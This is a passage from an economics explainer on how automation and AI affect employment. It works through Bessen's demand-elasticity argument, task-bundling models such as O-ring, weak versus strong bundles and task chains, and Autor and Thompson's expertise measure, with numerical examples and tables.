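Restrepo derives a more general formula for firms and industries that also allows for changes in their mix of tasks. If machines make some tasks very cheap, firms may rely more on those tasks and less on the ones people still do, which reduces employment further. He reports estimates that, in American industries in the 1990s and 2000s, going from no robots to ten per thousand workers raised an industry's value added by 12.5 percent but cut its employment by 6.25 percent. The growth in output was too small to offset the labour saved.

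Studies of individual firms often find that those that automate hire more people than their competitors do, but the industry may still lose jobs. A firm that cuts its price takes customers from its rivals, so demand for one firm's product is more elastic than demand for the industry's product.

### Textiles, steel and cars

In 1958 the American broadwoven textile industry employed more than 300,000 production workers, and the primary steel industry more than 500,000. By 2011 textiles employed only 16,000 and steel 100,000. But Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, shows that textiles, steel and car making had all added workers for many decades while productivity was rising fast. Over the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. Other things equal, meeting that demand would require more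 than three times as many workers.

Bessen's explanation is that demand becomes less elastic as a product gets cheaper. People will pay a high price for a first set of clothes, but may buy curtains only when cloth is cheap. While cloth is expensive, most uses are not worth the money, so a price cut leads to many new purchases. Once cloth is cheap, people already have their curtains, and another price cut adds few purchases.

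An invented example shows how this makes employment rise and then fall, even when each step saves the same proportion of labour. Suppose people have 100 possible uses for cloth, whose values are spread evenly between zero and $100, and they buy one unit for every use worth more than the price. At $80 they buy 20 units, at $40 they buy 60, at $20 they buy 80, and at $10 they buy 90. If the price halves each time because machines halve the labour needed per unit, an industry that starts with 1,000 workers grows to 1,500, returns to 1,000 and then shrinks to about 563.

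Bessen proves that several common distributions of values have this property. He estimates from historical data that the elasticity of demand for cotton cloth fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995. For steel it fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. If a free machine halved the labour per unit in the invented occupation, 1,000 jobs would become about 2,190 with cotton's 1810 elasticity and about 507 with its 1995 elasticity.

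Bessen calls these estimates very rough. His curves account for at least 98 percent of the variation in demand, but a flexible curve can usually fit a long, steady trend that closely. Rising incomes also increased demand, though Bessen argues that prices mattered more. From 1810 to 2011, American output per person rose thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than eight hundredfold. Imports also caused some of the later job losses. Actual employment falls below his estimates after 1995 in textiles and after 1982 in steel, and he attributes the gap to globalisation.

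If Bessen is right, faster technical progress means faster job growth in markets with a lot of unmet demand, and faster job losses in markets where people already have nearly all they want. Predicting whether an occupation will shrink therefore requires knowing how much more of its service people would buy at a lower price, as well as how fast AI is improving. That demand response may well differ between medical scans and software.

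Bessen limits his argument to the next ten or twenty years. After that, markets with elastic demand today may become saturated. AI may also completely replace people in many more occupations, and demand for those services would then no longer affect jobs. Rapid progress could shorten the period of growth. Demand for cotton textiles took more than a century to go from elastic to inelastic, but demand for a service whose price falls tenfold in a few years might become inelastic much sooner.

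Writers on AI often describe the hopeful case as an example of the Jevons paradox. Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that coal consumption soared after steam engines became more efficient because so many new uses for them became worthwhile. A more efficient engine needs less coal for each unit of work, which makes steam power cheaper. Total coal consumption rises if demand for steam power is elastic enough, and the same condition applies to labour.

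The paradox does not always occur. Imas imagines a firm with ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each worker learns to make ten a day and customers still want about the same number, the firm needs only one worker. It would have to sell more than a hundred a day before it hired anyone new.

### Where customers' savings go

The elasticity condition applies to a single occupation, and Restrepo considers it a mistake to use the condition to judge effects on the whole economy. The elasticity determines how spending moves between firms and industries, but that movement alone doesn't determine total employment or the average wage.

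Suppose the 1,000 workers in the invented occupation each earn $50,000, so customers spend $50 million a year on the service. A free machine halves the price, and the elasticity is 0.5. Employment falls by 293, and customers now spend about $35.4 million. That leaves them $14.6 million for other things, which is what the 293 workers used to earn. If all of it went to wages at the same pay, it would support 293 jobs elsewhere. If only 60 percent went to wages, it would directly support about 176, and the owners of the businesses would spend or invest the rest.

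By the same accounting, job losses elsewhere can offset growth in an occupation. With an elasticity of 2, the invented occupation gains 1,000 jobs, but customers' spending on its service doubles from $50 million to $100 million. If total spending has not grown, other businesses lose $50 million in sales, and some of them will need fewer workers.

The total effect of automation on the demand for labour depends partly on how much labour the growing industries use. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the composition effect and illustrate it with nineteenth-century American farming. As horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread between about 1850 and 1870, labour's share of farm income fell from 33 to 17 percent. But activity moved from farming to industry, where labour's share was higher, and new factory and office work helped raise labour's share in industry from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent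 by 1890. Demand for labour in the economy as a whole increased. When manufacturing gave way to services after 1987, the composition effect was small because labour's share was similar in the two.

The share of American labour on farms continued to shrink in the twentieth century, from 38.8 percent in 1900 to 1.7 percent in 1990, according to the US Department of Agriculture, or USDA (2012). The department cites mechanisation, economic conditions and the end of westward expansion as causes. Part of the fall reflects growth in other kinds of work, but the amount of farm work also fell. The USDA Economic Research Service found that total hours of farm labour dropped by 83 percent between 1948 and 2017. People did not eat many times as much when food became cheaper, so they had money left for manufactured goods and services, and unemployment did not rise to anything like 40 percent.

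This change was slow. Economic Research Service figures reproduced by Drumond (2007) show that farming still employed 21.5 percent of the workforce in 1930, 16 percent in 1945 and 4 percent in 1970. Over seventy years, much of the adjustment can happen as farmers retire and their children choose other work. If a service's costs halve in three years, most of the people who lose their jobs will be in the middle of their careers. Customers may also take longer to find new uses for their savings than employers take to cut staff, so total employment could fall for a while even if it later recovers.

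The jobs that replace lost ones may also require different skills or be in different places. An accountant who has spent twenty years preparing tax returns may not want, or be able to get, a job in the restaurant where her former clients now spend their savings. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, concludes that automation might not cause mass unemployment but could well force workers to make disruptive moves to new industries and occupations.

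Workers who cannot easily move bear most of the wage loss themselves, as in Restrepo's model. Acemoglu and colleagues looked for such losses among 500 groups of American workers, defined by characteristics such as education, age and gender, between 1980 and 2016. When a group lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12 percent relative to other groups, and its hours worked per person fell by 8.2 percent. Because these comparisons leave out any gains that automation brought to all the groups, they show that the exposed groups fell behind, but not whether those groups were worse off than they would have been without automation.

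## Economic models of jobs as bundles of tasks

The formula for employment in one occupation assumes that for every hour a machine saves, employers pay for one hour less of work. This is reasonable if a worker's tasks are independent, but in many jobs they aren't. For example, an accountant who starts from wrong figures will file a wrong tax return, however well she knows the law. Economists have recently built several models in which the tasks in a job depend on each other, and in these models two jobs with the same exposure score can have quite different prospects.

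### When task qualities multiply

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) builds on economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In this theory, one bad part can ruin the whole product, so the qualities of the parts multiply instead of adding up. Gans and Goldfarb apply this to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. They call this the focus mechanism.

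Suppose an accountant works eight hours a day and spends two hours on each of four tasks. The quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, and two hours gives a quality of 1. The day's output is the product of the four qualities, 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If software takes over one task at quality q, the accountant has 2.67 hours for each of the other three, and their quality rises to 4/3. Output is now q × (4/3)³, or 2.37q, so it rises if q exceeds 0.42, which means the software can do its task less than half as well as the accountant did and still increase output.

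| Tasks automated | Hours per remaining task | Output | Break-even q | Output if q = 0.5 | Output if q = 0.8 | Output if q = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.37q | 0.42 | 1.19 | 1.90 | 2.84 |
| 2 | 4 | 4q² | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.56 | 5.76 |
| 3 | 8 | 4q³ | 0.63 | 0.50 | 2.05 | 6.91 |
| 4 | none | q⁴ | 1 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 2.07 |

With three tasks automated, the break-even quality is 0.63, because the software's shortcomings now compound across three tasks. The best number of tasks to automate depends on q, and is one at a quality of 0.5, two at 0.8 and three at 1.2. At a quality of 1.2, automating the fourth task as well cuts output from 6.91 to 2.07. The software is better than the accountant originally was, but an accountant who spends the whole day on one task does it at quality 4. That last task is the bottleneck, though an employer who counts the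 accountant's salary might automate it well before the software reaches quality 4.

Firms can also automate several tasks at once instead of one at a time. Suppose q is 1 and each piece of software costs 1.45 units of output. After paying for the software, the firm is left with 0.92 units if it automates one task and 1.10 if it automates two, compared with 1 if it automates none. The firm therefore automates either two tasks or none, so a small fall in the price of software can change half the job at once.

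An exposure score is a weighted sum, so this accountant's score rises by 25 percentage points for each task the software can do. The score does not reflect that the second task is worth more to automate once the first is automated, or that the accountant puts the freed time to use. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that such scores overstate displacement when tasks are complements, that is, when doing one well makes the others more valuable.

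That conclusion doesn't follow from the rise in output alone. With q at 1, automating one task makes each accountant 2.37 times as productive. If customers want no more output than before, 422 accountants can do the work of 1,000. If the tasks were independent, automating one would free only a quarter of each day, and the same work would take 750 accountants. So where demand is unresponsive, the focus mechanism could make job losses worse.

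The effect on employment depends largely on whether customers receive better work or more of it. In accounting, better work can't substitute for more work, because each company needs its own accounts. If an accountant uses the freed time to serve the same clients better, and they will pay for that, the firm keeps its staff. If they were happy with the old quality, the firm will give each accountant more clients, and it will need fewer accountants unless lower prices bring in enough new business.

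The numbers also depend on the assumption that quality rises in proportion to time. If it rose only with the square root of time, automating one task would give an output of 1.54q, so the software would need a quality of 0.65. If extra time added nothing, the software would have to match the accountant. Workers also cannot always move their time between tasks as the model requires. For example, an auditor who has to count stock when the warehouse closes can't use time freed in the morning to count it more carefully. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) notes that most models of bundled tasks assume perfectly flexible workers, and very few allow for anything less.

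### Jobs with few core tasks

Imas and his co-author use the O-ring model to argue that some jobs with modest exposure scores are in more danger than jobs with high ones. If a machine takes over one task, a worker who had twenty still has nineteen to do, while a worker who had only one has none left.

Employers also have more reason to automate the narrow job. Imas and his co-author imagine that automating a task costs $10 million. If the task is the whole job of 200 workers who each cost $60,000 a year, the firm saves $12 million a year and recovers its money in ten months. If it is one of twenty equal tasks in their job, the firm saves at most $600,000 a year and needs almost 17 years to recover its money.

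Imas and his co-author use long-haul trucking as their main example. The driver's work is mostly moving the truck safely from one place to another, while other people handle loading and logistics. Aurora Innovation and Kodiak Robotics already run autonomous trucks on restricted routes. Warehouse work, such as picking and packing, is similarly narrow. A management consultant's tasks, by contrast, include research, data analysis, slides and client meetings, and they depend on one another. The consultant scores higher for exposure to language models, but Imas and his co-author think the driver's job is at greater risk.

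The point about incentives is convincing, but the number of tasks in a job depends on who draws up the list. A short list might count "driving a truck" as one task, while a longer one would separate out inspecting the brakes, securing the load and dealing with a breakdown at night. A haulage company has to find someone else to do these things before it can manage without the driver.

Few occupations consist mainly of one kind of task. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) sorted about 19,000 O\*NET tasks into 38 categories and estimated how much time workers in each occupation spend on each category. A single category took up more than half the time in only 2 percent of occupations. But a job with three core tasks could still be vulnerable if one system did all three. And, as a reader of Imas's essay objected, a job with many tasks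 becomes a job with few as automation proceeds, so its protection may end suddenly.

### Weak and strong bundles

Counting a job's tasks does not show whether an employer can separate them. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks, in which AI either helps a person with one task or takes it over and leaves the person only the other. The bundle is weak if separating the tasks costs little, and the job then narrows. If separation is expensive, the bundle is strong, and the worker keeps both tasks and performs better with AI's help.

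Suppose a call centre is deciding whether to split calls between software and its agents. An average call takes $10 worth of an agent's time, $6 for a routine part and $4 for a delicate part. Software could do the routine part for $1, but the agent would then need another $2 worth of time to find out what had already happened, so a split call would cost $7. If the agent handled the whole call with the software's help, it would cost $8, so the firm splits the job. If catching up took more than $3 worth of the agent's time, the firm would leave the whole call with the agent.

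Splitting the call reduces the cost of the agent's labour from $10 to $6. If prices follow costs and the elasticity of demand is 0.5, employment falls from 1,000 agents to about 717, or to about 894 if the firm keeps the calls whole. Splitting would eliminate no jobs if demand were elastic enough, which is why Garicano and colleagues say that weak bundles expose workers to substitution only "once product demand is sufficiently inelastic".

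With a strong bundle, a person still handles every call but works faster, so the firm needs fewer agents if the number of calls barely grows. Garicano and colleagues argue that bundling protects jobs and the workers' share of revenue. In this example, bundling protects both better than splitting the job would, but employment still falls.

In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano names three things that hold a bundle of tasks together. One is that employers often can't tell in advance which tasks a customer will need. For example, a call about a small bug may uncover a serious problem with the account. Wu spent time at a customer service firm in Hangzhou that had used its own specialised AI model for two years and still relied on people to notice what callers didn't say outright. A senior manager there said that separating this work from routine tasks would mean constant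 switching between AI and people, and "the coordination cost would be too high".

Tasks also stay together when what a worker learns from one helps with another. An accountant who has gone through a client's books, for example, can give that client better advice. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, models this effect. In the model, output hardly changes when machines can do only the first few tasks in such a group, because workers keep doing some of those tasks themselves to stay good at the rest. Output rises more once machines can do the remaining tasks, because workers no longer need the practice. A firm might therefore have capable bookkeeping software for years and see little change in its staffing.

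The third is joint responsibility. When several contributions produce one result, it is hard to tell which caused a failure. If AI drafts an audit, banks and regulators still want an accountant to sign it so that they can hold a person liable. Frey and Osborne gave both accountants and bookkeeping clerks a probability of automation above 90 percent, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of accountants to grow by 5 percent through 2034 and the number of bookkeeping clerks to fall by 6 percent. Garicano uses joint responsibility to explain the difference. This protection comes from law and custom, so better AI does not remove it directly, but a legislature could.

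### Chains of steps

Dependence between tasks can also draw work away from people. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a series of steps in a fixed order. Whenever AI does a step, a person has to check the result. But if AI does several steps in a row, which they call a chain, the person checks only the last one. If a check takes time t and AI succeeds at each step with some probability, the expected time is

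time for a chain = t ÷ (product of the success probabilities)

because the worker has to repeat the whole attempt until it succeeds.

In one example, a job has four steps, two of which suit AI fairly well. Each of these two takes, say, 8 minutes by hand. Instructing the AI and checking its work takes 6 minutes per attempt, and each attempt has a 70 percent chance of success. The other two steps take 6 minutes each by hand, and AI succeeds at them only 30 percent of the time. If the two kinds of step alternate, the firm uses no AI, because doing a suitable step alone with AI takes an average of 6 ÷ 0.7, or 8.6 minutes, which is slower than by hand. The whole job then takes 28 minutes. If the two suitable steps are consecutive, AI does both and the worker checks only once, which takes an average of 6 ÷ 0.49, or 12.2 minutes, instead of 16. This reduces the job to 24.2 minutes. Half the steps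 suit AI in both cases, so a score based on a list of steps would be the same.

A chain of AI steps can even include one that people do better. In another example, AI succeeds only 30 percent of the time at the middle of three steps. The step before it is slow to do by hand and slow to check, but AI nearly always gets it right. If the firm considered each step separately and gave it to whichever of the worker or AI did it better, the three would take 35.4 minutes. Giving all three to AI and checking only the final result takes 15.6 minutes. Having one task that AI does badly may therefore not protect a worker from automation.

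The result depends on the final check catching errors made earlier in the chain. An accountant looking at a finished tax return may not notice that the AI misread an invoice three steps earlier, and a check that catches such errors would take longer for a long chain than for a short one. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that checking time might grow with the length of the chain, but reply that adding a step is still worthwhile if the extra checking takes less time than doing that step separately.

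To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined the 2023 exposure ratings with data on what people use Claude for. The tasks people gave to AI tended to cluster, in runs averaging 1.45 tasks, longer than chance would produce. After adjusting for the type of occupation or activity, a task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to go to AI if the task next to it did, a sizeable difference given that AI did only about 13 percent of tasks overall. But O\*NET doesn't record the order in which people do their tasks, so they had a language model infer it.

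They also used 525 business processes whose steps practitioners had recorded in order. Where the exposed steps were more scattered, AI did a smaller share of the work, as the model predicts. They found no clear effect of this kind in the O\*NET data. The business processes have a better record of the order of steps, but their measure of AI use is weaker because the researchers had to infer it from similar O\*NET tasks. The evidence suggests that the order of work affects how much AI is used for exposed tasks, but it does not yet cover staffing.

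### Redrawing the boundaries of jobs

The discussion so far has assumed that the tasks in each job are fixed, but over time a firm can also move tasks between jobs. Broader jobs require fewer hand-offs between workers, but they leave skilled workers doing some tasks that don't need their skills. Demirer and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with a professor who wipes the board after a lecture. The university pays professorial rates for those minutes, but finding and instructing someone else would cost more.

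In the model, a job's hourly wage equals the total skill it requires. One example includes a task that needs 3 units of skill and takes one hour, followed by a task that needs 1 unit and takes two hours. Handing over takes three hours after the first task and half an hour after the second. One person doing both skips the first handover, so the cost is 4 × 3.5, or 14. Two people cost 3 × 4 plus 1 × 2.5, or 14.5, so the firm keeps the job whole. If AI does the first task, and checking its work also takes an hour but needs only 1 unit of skill, one person costs 7 and two cost 6.5, so the firm splits the job.

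With different numbers in the model, AI would push firms towards broader jobs, because a worker who no longer needs a rare skill for one task is cheaper to employ on several. Demirer and colleagues therefore do not predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, argues that a machine with a standard interface tends to split a job, while one whose operator needs to know the context tends to widen it. For example, software that turns any invoice file into a ledger can run in a separate office, but software that repeatedly prompts its user to judge whether a payment is unusual for a particular client is most useful to the accountant who knows that client. AI can also move the boundary between jobs without automating any task, for example by summarising a file so well that a new person can take it over in minutes.

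In Garicano's model, a strong bundle can also save a senior job while eliminating a junior one. For example, a law partner might hand document review to an associate. If review software works best for someone who knows the whole case, the partner takes the review back and the associate's job disappears. Garicano is optimistic about employment overall, but he accepts that the disruption of junior careers is real.

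Direct evidence of firms rearranging tasks is scarce. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) looks for it in job postings on the freelance marketplace Upwork. Postings that involved AI included slightly more tasks than others and were more likely to combine tasks that clients had rarely requested together before generative AI. Fixed-price budgets for the AI postings were about 52 percent higher than for other postings in the same line of work and month.

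This fits the idea that AI is changing which tasks go together, though the researchers, who work for OpenAI and Upwork, present it as descriptive evidence. Clients who want AI skills may simply have bigger and more unusual projects. Freelance projects are also a special case, since a client can post only work an outsider can do.

### Which workers gain when a job changes

If a job survives but its tasks change, some workers will suit the new version better than others. Freund and Mann built a model in which each worker has a separate skill level for each task. Their example is two lawyers, one strong at processing documents and the other at dealing with clients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first produces $120 an hour on documents and $60 with clients, and the second the reverse. If each splits their time equally, both average $90. When software takes over the documents, the first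 lawyer drops to $60 and the second rises to $120, ignoring any general gain from the software, even though they share an occupation and therefore an exposure score.

Nobody observes such skills directly, so Freund and Mann inferred them from the wages and job changes of Americans in a survey that began in 1979. For example, someone who earns well in two occupations that both require coding is probably good at coding. They then simulated what would happen if language models automated information-processing tasks. In the simulation, office workers who excelled at those tasks, and had chosen their jobs for that reason, left and took large pay cuts. Colleagues who were better with customers stayed and earned more. The biggest gains went to people who moved into office jobs after being kept out by their weakness in the automated tasks.

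The 2025 version held the price of each occupation's output fixed. Using a newer version that lets the whole economy adjust, Freund and Mann (2026) project that moderate exposure benefits workers on average and high exposure harms them, with wide differences within each occupation. They also project that pay for social skills will rise, pay for analytical skills will fall, and low earners will gain more than high earners. Freund (2026) describes this as an "if-then" analysis, and it concerns wages more than numbers of jobs. The results give a reason to doubt that an occupation's average pay measures how its original workers fared, since those who lost most may have left it.

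The same problem affects studies that compare exposed and unexposed occupations. If firms in exposed occupations are also redrawing jobs, the estimate mixes the effect of that change with the effect of automation. Gans pointed out in an earlier summary of his paper that the error can go in either direction, so researchers have to measure how the jobs changed.

### Recognising a strong bundle in advance

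These models can easily explain an outcome after the fact, as the case of travel agents shows. US employment of travel agents is more than 60 percent below its dot-com-era peak. Garicano argues that searching for flights and issuing tickets formed a weak bundle, so websites took over that work and the remaining agents moved into planning expensive trips. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025.

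But an economist who applied Garicano's three tests in 1999 could have called the travel agent's job a strong bundle. Customers often didn't know what they wanted, an agent who had arranged a family's last holiday could arrange the next one better, and someone had to be accountable if the hotel was unfinished. Most customers were willing to give up this help for a cheaper ticket. The rise in average earnings is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the average would rise if the lower-paid agents were the ones who left.

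If economists call a bundle weak whenever the job disappears and strong whenever it survives, no evidence could disprove the theory, and it cannot help anyone choose a career. Garicano seems aware of this problem. According to the summary of his July 2026 talk in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), he admitted that good research on which bundles will survive is lacking.

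Researchers could measure many of the relevant factors before the outcome is known. A call centre's old records would show how many calls began as routine and became something else. When an accountant goes on leave, her employer can directly measure how long a hand-off takes by timing how long a colleague needs to become familiar with her files. Laws and contracts specify which documents need a qualified person's signature. Demirer and colleagues also mention an index of how much coordination each occupation requires, which Lee and Makridis built from O\*NET data in 2023.

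Another sign of a weak bundle is that businesses already buy the task on its own. Upwork is a rough test of this, because clients there were buying individual tasks before most of them had used a chatbot. Content writing behaved like a weak bundle. Chin and colleagues report that postings for it fell more than twice as fast as postings overall between early 2023 and early 2025. But postings for video and animation, which clients also bought separately, grew by about a third relative to the marketplace. A task that is easy to separate is at risk only once AI can do it well enough, and even then demand for it may grow.

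Researchers could test the theory fairly by ranking occupations by bundle strength now, publishing the ranking, and later comparing occupations with similar exposure and similar demand. If those with weak bundles did no worse, that would be evidence against the theory. The ranking could become outdated, however, because AI itself can make hand-offs easier by keeping notes and briefing the next person, so a bundle that is strong today may be weak in five years. Garicano considers this kind of unbundling a greater threat to workers than automation. If coordination becomes easy enough, he expects AI to take over more of the tasks and leave only stripped-down jobs, which more people could do for less pay.

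The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan questions the task model itself. In a comment that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, he asks readers whether they could divide their own job into well-defined tasks such that automating every task would automate the whole job. He suspects most would say no. He argues that the model seems plausible for other people's jobs because we don't see their nuances.

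If he is right, the problem affects the bundle models as well as the exposure scores. The O-ring calculation requires a count of tasks, and Demirer and colleagues let firms group steps freely but take the steps themselves as given. An incomplete list can still be useful, since the 2023 ratings predicted fairly well which tasks people would bring to Claude. But a forecast that a job will disappear requires a list that is complete, or at least contains everything customers would pay for.

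Introspection has its own bias, since people may overrate the subtlety of their work. A travel agent in 1999 might have sincerely said that no list of tasks could fully describe the job. But the customers who switched to websites had decided they could do without whatever such a list left out.

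## Long-run data on occupations whose tasks were automated

Computers have been taking over office and factory tasks for long enough that economists can check what happened to the workers who did them. In 1980, American accounting clerks earned about $13.07 an hour, adjusted for inflation, and stock and inventory clerks earned $14.30. Both jobs involved a lot of record-keeping that software would soon do, so their exposure scores would have been similar. By 2018, accounting clerks' pay had risen 39 percent to $18.17, while their number had fallen from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks' pay had fallen 13 percent to $12.43, while their number had risen from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

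In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) attribute the difference to the kind of task each job lost. Software took over the easier part of accounting clerks' work, such as basic bookkeeping, and left problem-solving that requires training. It took over the harder part of stockroom work, such as computing prices and compiling inventories, and left counting, stocking and weighing.

### Easy tasks and expert tasks

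Expertise here means scarce, specialised knowledge that a task requires and the market pays for. Autor and Thompson assume that people who can do a harder task can also do every easier one, and that each worker in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that are not automated. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter the occupation.

Suppose 1,000 people have abilities spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a job consists of three tasks that require levels 2, 5 and 8. Only the 200 people at level 8 or above qualify. If a machine takes over the level-8 task, the hardest remaining task is level 5, so 500 people qualify. Newcomers enter the occupation, which raises employment and puts downward pressure on pay. If the machine takes over the level-2 task instead, the same 200 people spend all their time on the two harder tasks, produce more and earn more.

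The second case does not explain a fall in employment, because all 200 people still qualify. In the formal model, an occupation that loses only easy tasks keeps the same number of workers and shrinks only relative to occupations that have opened up. The model therefore explains the growth in inventory clerks better than the loss of half a million accounting clerks. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that accounting clerk jobs may also have been lost because faster clerks soon met all the demand for their work. They rule this out in the model by assuming that demand for every occupation is elastic.

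In the model, as machines move from easier to harder tasks, an occupation's wage rises while they take over the supporting work, then drops abruptly when they automate the last expert task. Employment jumps at that point and then declines slowly. Total output grows throughout, but some group of workers always loses.

In practice, automation need not follow this order. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson describe how Amazon's inventory systems first removed much of the thinking from warehouse work. The company's newer robots may now remove much of the physical work, which could leave fewer jobs, but more technical and better-paid ones. Automation also began with expert tasks in the Industrial Revolution, when factories displaced skilled handloom weavers after 1815 and gave people simpler work. Working-class living standards took about five decades to start rising.

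### Measuring expertise from wording

Autor and Thompson score the words in each task's official description instead of judging the task by hand, because a researcher who knows that accounting clerks' pay rose might be inclined to call their remaining tasks expert. They reason that specialists invent short terms for things they deal with often and other people rarely meet. An expert word should therefore be rare in ordinary text and appear mostly in one subject. "Elasticity" qualifies because it usually appears in economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it doesn't qualify because it appears in writing about law, medicine, literature and many other subjects.

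The frequencies come from a guide for educators that covers 60,000 samples of school and college texts. The score for a word is

word score = 100 − 10 × (log₁₀ U + 4)

where U is the word's frequency per million words, adjusted downward if the word appears in few subjects. "Color" scores 39 and "luminance" 69.5, which makes luminance about a thousand times less common. The score for a task is the average over its words, leaving out very common ones such as "the", and the score for an occupation is the average over its tasks. Autor and Thompson then rescale the results so that the average in 1980 is 0 and one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread between occupations, is 1. On this scale janitors score −1.23, electricians 0.91 and computer scientists 1.33.

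The expertise measure gives some odd results. "Mop" looks like an expert word because textbooks seldom mention mops, so Autor and Thompson correct the scores using a list of 3,000 words that ten-year-olds know. Descriptions of managers' work use common phrases such as "improve efficiency", and among managers a higher expertise score goes with lower pay. Dental assistants score 2.11, well above computer scientists, who earn more than twice as much.

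Across all occupations, however, the score tracks pay fairly well. Occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on expertise paid about 18 percent more in 1980 and 36 percent more in 2018. Adjusting for schooling and the broad type of work reduced the differences to about 7 and 13 percent.

Autor and Thompson compared the 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* with the 2018 edition of O\*NET to find out which tasks each occupation had gained and lost. Because the two sources describe the same work in different words, Autor and Thompson used a language model to turn each task description into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. They counted a 1977 task as retained if it had a close enough match in 2018, and as removed if it didn't. They counted a 2018 task without a 1977 match as added.

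For example, a file clerk in 1977 might "operate keypunch to enter data on tabulating cards", which has no match in the 2018 task list. The 2018 list includes entering data into computer systems, which has no match in 1977. The method counts one task as lost and another as gained, though a file clerk might consider them the same task done with different equipment.

### Pay and employment in 303 occupations

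Autor and Thompson then compared these changes with pay and employment in 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. Among occupations of the same broad type that gained or lost the same share of tasks, an extra 0.1 standard deviations of expertise per decade went with pay growth about 1.8 percentage points higher and employment growth about 5 points lower. Gaining 10 percent more tasks in a decade, by contrast, went with faster growth in both, by about 3 points for pay and 14 points for employment.

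The quantity result is consistent with Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, in which losing tasks reduces the demand for labour. According to the expertise result, pay and jobs can move in opposite directions, depending on whether the lost tasks were easy or hard for that occupation. The same task can be easy in one occupation and hard in another. Proofreading is a minor chore for a professor but skilled work for an editorial assistant, so software that does it can help the professor and hurt the assistant.

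These patterns are statistically clear, but they explain only a small share of the differences between occupations. Changes in expertise alone explain about 3.5 percent of the differences in pay growth and 2.3 percent of the differences in employment growth. Changes in the number of tasks explain about 8 percent of the differences in pay growth and 13 percent of those in employment growth. Even a forecaster who had known in 1980 exactly which tasks would disappear would have predicted a particular occupation's pay and employment growth poorly.

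A correlation between lost tasks and lost jobs also does not show which caused the other, since an employer with fewer clerks may rearrange their work. Autor and Thompson therefore ran another test using only information from the start of the period. A language model labelled about half of all 1977 tasks as routine. Routine tasks made up 66 percent of the tasks that later disappeared and 17 percent of the new ones. For each occupation, the researchers calculated the share of routine tasks and how the average expertise would change if all those tasks vanished.

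The routine share is in effect an exposure score for the computer age. Among occupations of the same broad type, each additional 10 percent of tasks that were routine went with pay growth about 1 percentage point lower per decade. The routine share had no clear relationship with employment. The estimate is close to zero, but its margin of error includes employment growth almost 4 percentage points faster or slower per decade for the same 10 percent. An economist could not have used this score to tell which clerical jobs would grow and which would shrink.

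The predicted change in expertise predicted pay better than employment. Compared with other occupations, pay grew more slowly where the routine tasks were the expert ones and faster where they were the easy ones. The predicted effect on employment appears only after Autor and Thompson drop four occupations: telephone operators, lathe and milling machine operators, textile machine operators, and a residual group of office machine operators. With all four included, the estimate is about a tenth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

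Autor and Thompson attribute the collapse of employment in those four occupations to automation and international trade. They had already excluded typists, mail carriers and bank tellers from this test because all the tasks in those jobs in 1977 counted as routine, which left nothing to score. The employment test that supports the expertise theory therefore omits several of the most exposed occupations. The theory may work well for occupations that lose some of their tasks but still be a poor guide to those that lose nearly all of them.

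### Taxi drivers and proofreaders

Autor and Thompson often illustrate the theory with taxi drivers and proofreaders. Taxi drivers "once relied on deep knowledge of local streets", as Thompson told MIT Sloan, and satellite navigation made that knowledge much less valuable. Proofreaders lost easier work. In 1977 their tasks included placing the proof and the original side by side on a reading board and comparing figures on one record with the same figures on others.

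The table combines the clerks' figures with those on the charts in Autor and Thompson's lecture *Expertise* (2026).

| Occupation | Tasks that machines took over | Change in jobs, 1980–2018 | Change in hourly pay, 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Mostly easy | −32% | +39% |
| Proofreaders | Mostly easy | −60% | +44% |
| Inventory clerks | Mostly expert | +175% | −13% |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | Mostly expert | +249% | +16% |
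| Other occupations | | +49% | +20% |

All four occupations moved in the predicted direction relative to the rest, but the taxi drivers' pay is weak support. It rose by 16 percent while pay elsewhere rose by 20 percent, which is a relative fall of only about 3 percent in 38 years. The growth in their numbers is much more striking. The number of drivers had risen 40 percent by 2000 and then grew about two and a half times by 2018. (The lecture gives this later growth as 209 percent, which comes from subtracting 40 from 249. The correct figure is about 149 percent.)

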